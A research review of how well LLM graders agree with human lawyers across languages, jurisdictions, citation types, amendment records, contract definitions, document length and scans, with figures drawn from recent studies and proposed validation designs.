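Studies have often found that LLM graders score inconsistently across languages. Fu and Liu had graders score equivalent text in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. This figure measures whether a grader gives the same score in each language, not how often it agrees with people. Still, it means that a grader's agreement with people in one language is a weak guide to its agreement with them in others.

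Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four open models, all now fairly old, as graders in 27 languages. On translations involving African languages, the models' scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.46 with human scores, depending on the model and the prompt. The study had no other human scores for non-English output, so its results for summaries and question answering in other languages remain unvalidated.

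Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect of translating a grader's instructions into Spanish depends on the model. On human-written Spanish texts, the translation raised Gemma's average score by 1.84 points on a five-point scale but lowered a Qwen model's by 0.91. Part of Gemma's increase may have occurred because it scored unusually harshly with the basic English prompt. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translation may also explain some of the changes. A firm that translates its rubric for contracts in another language should still expect to validate the translated version separately, even if the language is widely spoken.

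Law and language usually change together, which makes a fall in agreement hard to explain. If a grader does worse on German contracts than on American ones, the cause could be German law, the German language or both. Comparing Florida with California isolates the law because both use English. To isolate the language, researchers could use a collection like the 25 terms of service described in *AGB-DE* (2024), each of which is in English, Italian, German and Polish.

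### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have had lawyers from two jurisdictions label the same output and then compared the same grader with both groups. Most existing studies cover only one country each. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German legal reasoning, graders differed in strictness but ranked 12 AI systems in a similar order. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI answers in a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official examiners did, and missed many of the weaknesses they had found.

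These studies can't show whether LLM graders are worse at Polish law than at German law, because they used different tasks, models and human graders. The human rights study by Raina and colleagues and the Swiss exams in *LEXam* also differ in these ways. GPT-4o's lenient grading in the Polish study could be due to the law, the language, the age of the model or an unusually strict committee.

Research on unfair terms in consumer contracts comes closer, but it mostly applies European standards. *CLAUDETTE* (2018) describes a detector built from 50 online terms of service, with labels from clearly fair to clearly unfair. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) notes that this system judges fairness by EU law. *LegalBench* (2023) includes a task, also based on European consumer law, with eight categories of potentially unfair terms, including mandatory arbitration.

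The *LegalBench* task only requires a model to name the category of potentially unfair term, so the right answer would be the same in any country. Whether an arbitration clause is a fault can depend on local law, and *ContractNerd* rated one low risk in a California lease. A model can therefore score highly at spotting potentially unfair terms and still often be wrong about whether a particular country's law allows them.

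A study to settle the question could start with Florida and California, which share a language. Three lawyers from each state would label the same clauses under their own state's law, without seeing any grader's verdict. The set would need about 100 clauses faulty only in Florida, 100 faulty only in California, and similar numbers faulty in both or in neither. It would also need clauses other than non-competes, because California is almost always stricter about those, and a grader that flagged more clauses would seem to have learned California law.

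The researchers would run the same grader on every clause three times for each state: without naming the state, with its name, and with its name and the relevant statutes. If naming the state fixed most of the errors on clauses whose labels differ between states, the grader would need only the state's name to apply the right law. If only the statutes helped, it would need the text of the law too. If neither helped, a firm would need a different grader or a human reviewer for those clauses.

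The study should also report how often the lawyers within each state agree. Florida's test of reasonableness leaves more room for judgement than California's near-total ban, so a grader could agree less with Florida lawyers on non-competes simply because those lawyers agree less with one another. To measure the effect of language, the researchers could add German lawyers and give them and the grader the same contracts in German and English, with German law applying to both versions.

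## Differences between document types

A brief and a court opinion can cite the same case for the same rule, but a grader may be much better at checking one than the other. Contracts under the same law also differ in length, how often the parties have amended them, and how closely they follow a standard form. A rate of agreement between a grader and human experts measured on one type of document can therefore be wrong for another.

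### Court opinions and briefs

Verma altered real citations from two collections, one of US federal court opinions and one of Supreme Court briefs, and tested fourteen model configurations as graders. An easy alteration replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A medium alteration replaced it with a different case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs had no medium alterations because that collection lacked the necessary text. A hard alteration changed only the page number.

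Document type made little difference for easy errors, and the graders caught 93% to 100% of them in both collections. They also caught 74% to 93% of the medium errors in opinions. But they caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in opinions, compared with 52% to 83% in briefs, and every configuration did better on briefs, by 12 to 26 percentage points. The table shows five of the configurations, with Youden's J calculated from the published rates.

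| Grader | Wrong pages caught (opinions / briefs) | False alarms (opinions / briefs) | J (opinions / briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% / 83% | 11% / 12% | 0.45 / 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% / 82% | 13% / 14% | 0.47 / 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% / 54% | 4% / 5% | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% / 69% | 13% / 29% | 0.35 / 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 61% / 80% | 35% / 51% | 0.26 / 0.29 |

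Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at telling wrong pages from right ones in briefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mostly flagged more citations there, including sound ones. The J values are rough because the false-alarm rates also cover citations without a page number, for which the grader received the whole opinion.

Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower propositions because they argue for a result, so a wrong page creates a clearer mismatch. This is plausible, but Verma did not measure how narrow the propositions were. The collections also differ in other ways. For example, all the briefs come from Supreme Court cases. Lawyers could test the explanation by rating how specific each proposition is, then comparing catch rates for equally specific propositions in the two collections.

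Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between briefs and court opinions. The collection of briefs has only about 100 suitable citations with page numbers, so the 82% catch rate has a 95% interval of about 73% to 88%. Even the low end is well above the same grader's 60% on opinions. A firm that validated the grader on briefs would expect it to catch about 16 of 20 wrong page numbers, but in court opinions it would catch about 12.

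### Why graders missed wrong pages

In one hard example, a passage quotes the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from a securities case. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that does not appear on page 371. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 similarly wrote that the page "expressly states" something it does not.

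Most of the hard examples contained quotations. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could therefore have flagged most of these errors, although it would also flag accurate quotations that the author had shortened or that a scan had garbled.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told graders to check quotations and look for support on the cited page itself. It raised both catch rates and false alarms, and Verma concludes that it made models more sceptical overall but not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate on opinions tripled from 12% to 36% while its catch rate rose from 59% to 78%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since on briefs its catch rate for wrong pages rose from 54% to 77% while its false-alarm rate rose only from 5% to 7%. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 20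 wrong pages, Opus with the stricter prompt would catch about 15 instead of 11, but would also raise about 17 more false alarms.

### What the analysts agreed on

Verma's three analysts matched the labels an average of 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs, but one of them matched only 77% and 70%. The analysts also had the full text of each cited opinion, whereas a grader checking a page citation saw only the cited page. An analyst could therefore have accepted a wrong page because the opinion supported the point on another page.

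Only ten citations from each collection were labelled by all three analysts. On briefs, the analysts were unanimous on eight of the ten. Kappa was nevertheless −0.07, while AC1 was 0.85. Verma attributes the low kappa to one verdict dominating and takes the AC1 as a sign of real agreement. The published figures fit only one pattern, in which all eight unanimous items received the same verdict and one analyst dissented on each of the other two.

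That verdict was presumably "not on point", since most of the ten citations were altered. The analysts therefore agreed well on rejecting altered citations, but they did not unanimously accept any citation in a brief. This matters for the false-alarm rates, which assume that the unaltered citations are sound. The paper also describes seven of the ten as medium alterations, but the study could not construct medium alterations for briefs, so it is unclear what kinds of error the analysts saw.

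The ten opinion citations are better evidence. The analysts were unanimous on nine of them, and kappa was 0.86, a value possible only if both verdicts were common.

### Replaced documents and incomplete records

A grader can check a quotation correctly and still miss that a later document has replaced the source. Developers often supply an amendment record, a list of which documents have replaced which, but such records are rarely complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested the effect of gaps in these records.

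The test used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, because their publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. For each one, the researchers wrote a faulty answer that cited the old standard as current. They also wrote three correct answers:

- one citing the new standard
- one citing the old standard, for a date before its replacement
- one citing a different old standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced

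The grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document, but no sentence stating that the new one replaced the old. The researchers counted a fault as caught only if the grader gave the replacement as the reason.

With a complete record, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, which a simple lookup would also do. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each grader caught.

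| Grader | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The record made every grader worse on these faults, even when its wording was literally true. The result was similar when the researchers deleted a second random half, although the two halves shared 12 standards. Gemini passed all 23 of the faults it missed without comment, so a lawyer would have seen no sign of a problem. When the researchers let graders report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other three graders rarely or never did.

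A validation with complete records would give Gemini a sensitivity of 100%. If a share g of the replacements is missing at random, its sensitivity in use is:

sensitivity = (1 − g) × 100% + g × (1 / 24)

This gives 90% if 10% of the replacements are missing and 71% if 30% are. Gemini caught 43 of the 48 faults (90%) from the texts alone, so the record lowers the number of faults it catches once more than about 10% of the replacements are missing.

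The record did reduce false alarms, however. From the texts alone, Gemini wrongly flagged 6 of the 48 standards that a newer standard had only updated, and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8. With the record, neither flagged any. Warning the graders about gaps restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but also brought back about as many false alarms as before.

A developer could instead run the lookup separately and show the grader only the documents. The lookup would catch the 24 recorded replacements and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48. The false alarms on updated standards would remain.

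### Amended contracts and statutes

These results come from technical standards, and contract amendments may be harder to recognise. A new internet standard often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract. From the texts alone, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 30 of 33 replacements when the titles were nearly identical, but only 7 of 15 when the titles differed. Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15, respectively.

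A contract amendment can be a one-page letter that replaces a single clause and looks nothing like the original agreement. The study did not test partial amendments or chains of them. A firm would need to test both, with some amendments missing from the record, before relying on a grader to find the current terms.

The researchers first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, using an amendment record that an AI system had extracted. The answer key failed their quality checks because human reviewers disagreed with its outcome on 18 of 60 cases. A developer who validates a grader on amended regulations may therefore have to spend as much effort on the reference labels as on the grader.

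Successive versions of a statute can cause the opposite problem because they look almost identical. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of articles in French tax law. Article 219 of the tax code, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and has set it at 25% since 2022. A grader that checks a claim about the 2018 rate against today's text would accept 25% and reject the correct figure of 33⅓%.

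Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about earlier or future versions of the law. The models answered 2.7% correctly on average when they could search only the current text, and 98.3% when they could search every version. The low figure is partly due to the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only questions that the models could not answer from memory, and almost none that could be answered from the current text. The high figure is more useful because it shows that the models could apply old law once they had the right version.

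Cymbler and colleagues scored the answers with fixed rules instead of an LLM grader because they feared the grader would share the models' bias towards current law. They did not test this, but the concern is reasonable for any check on an old contract or tax return.

### Definitions elsewhere in the contract

Contracts often give ordinary words a special meaning in a definitions section. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, this duty does not cover a confusingly similar name, though someone who reads only that clause might think it does.

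Many AI tools give a model only the passages that a search selects. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. They also gave GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions about contracts, including many chosen for their difficulty. Its accuracy was 78.7% without the definitions and 84.0% with them. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones.

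Some of those errors may be faults in the answer key, which a language model drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, both supported the key on only 13. Definitions can also refer to other parts of a contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

Repeating a question was a weak safeguard against wrong answers. On questions with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 229 errors, and on 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The model was answering questions, not grading, but a grader that lacks a term's definition could make the same mistake just as consistently.

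Experts can also misread a contract's defined terms if they label extracts, like the short excerpts in LePhantomCite, without seeing the rest of the document. The grader and the lawyers might then agree on the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks", and both be wrong. To avoid this, the lawyers should label each clause with the whole contract in front of them, and the grader should receive only what it would have in use.

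### Length, tables and scans

The documents used to validate graders are often much shorter than the documents a firm needs to check. The longest document in RAGTruth, a standard test of whether AI answers stick to their sources, is 2,632 tokens (about 2,000 words), according to *Fast and Faithful* (2026). *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of legal document review, found no dataset for its task with documents longer than about 12,000 tokens. Tests on documents of these lengths can't show how a grader would handle a 200-page credit agreement.

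*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o, on Chinese financial documents with planted errors. The best F1 score was much lower for some document types than for others.

| Document type | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Industry research reports | 60% |
| Regulatory documents | 50% |
| Tender announcements | 45% |
| Legal documents | 29% |
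| Company bylaws | 17% |
| Bond prospectuses | 10% |

He and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to length, since the research reports were short and the prospectuses very long. But the researchers also planted different kinds of errors. In research reports they planted mostly mistakes in dates, units and calculations, and in contracts and legal documents mostly conflicting clauses or wrong legal references. Longer documents also had fewer errors per page. A separate set of documents, about 16 times as long as those in the main set, had 3.5 errors per document, compared with 4.2 in the main set. Rarer errors lower F1 even if a grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate per sentence stay the same.

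Human readers also found only 44% to 61% of the planted errors, depending on the category, although about 84% of the errors they marked were real. If a developer relies on experts to find the faults in long documents, the reference labels will probably be incomplete. Planting errors avoids part of this problem because the developer knows where they are.

Other evidence suggests that length alone is not always harmful. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the graded texts by length. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer in three of six datasets, but in another it peaked at moderate lengths, and in a fifth some graders did better on longer texts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered a grader's recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm,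 raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A firm may therefore risk more by sending the grader a superseded draft of a contract than by sending too many pages.

There is less evidence on tables and scans. He et al. include an example of a report that states growth of 10.9% above a table showing 5.7%. They converted tables to plain text and corrected structural errors by hand, so their results do not show what happens when a conversion puts a number in the wrong column.

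Signed contracts often reach a model as scans because the parties print the digital text, sign it and scan it, as *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) explains. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) gives an example from historical documents where small recognition errors change a model's answer. Neither study measured a grader's agreement with lawyers on scanned contracts. A developer could measure this agreement with little effort by printing and scanning an existing validation set, then rerunning the grader and comparing its results with the same labels.

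### Standard and negotiated contracts

A grader can also seem to read a standard contract well because it can predict what such contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause from each of several contracts and tested whether language models could predict it. The models did well on deals that followed industry norms, even when given only the contract's title. Their accuracy fell to just above chance on an unusual contract for an artist.

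The models in that study predicted clauses rather than checking them, but a grader could rely on the same expectations. If nearly every supply contract in a validation set has a standard liability cap, a grader that assumes one is present will agree with the lawyers most of the time. But it will be least reliable on heavily negotiated contracts, which depart from the usual terms. *ContractEval* also found that models were significantly less accurate on rarer and longer clauses.

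Existing comparisons between contract types don't establish how large this effect is. Enguehard and colleagues used two collections of contracts, one with leases, non-disclosure agreements and share sales, and the other with promotion, licensing and outsourcing agreements. Their grader's correctness scores were closer to the lawyers' on the second collection, but this was probably because of the errors planted in that collection.

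*Generative Gap Filling* tests this more directly by redrafting contracts to reverse their direction. A developer could do the same with a validation set, for example by changing "the supplier's liability is limited to the fees paid" to "the supplier's liability is not limited to the fees paid". Lawyers would relabel the altered clauses, and the developer would count how often the grader's verdict changed when theirs did. A grader that passes both versions is relying on what the clause usually says.
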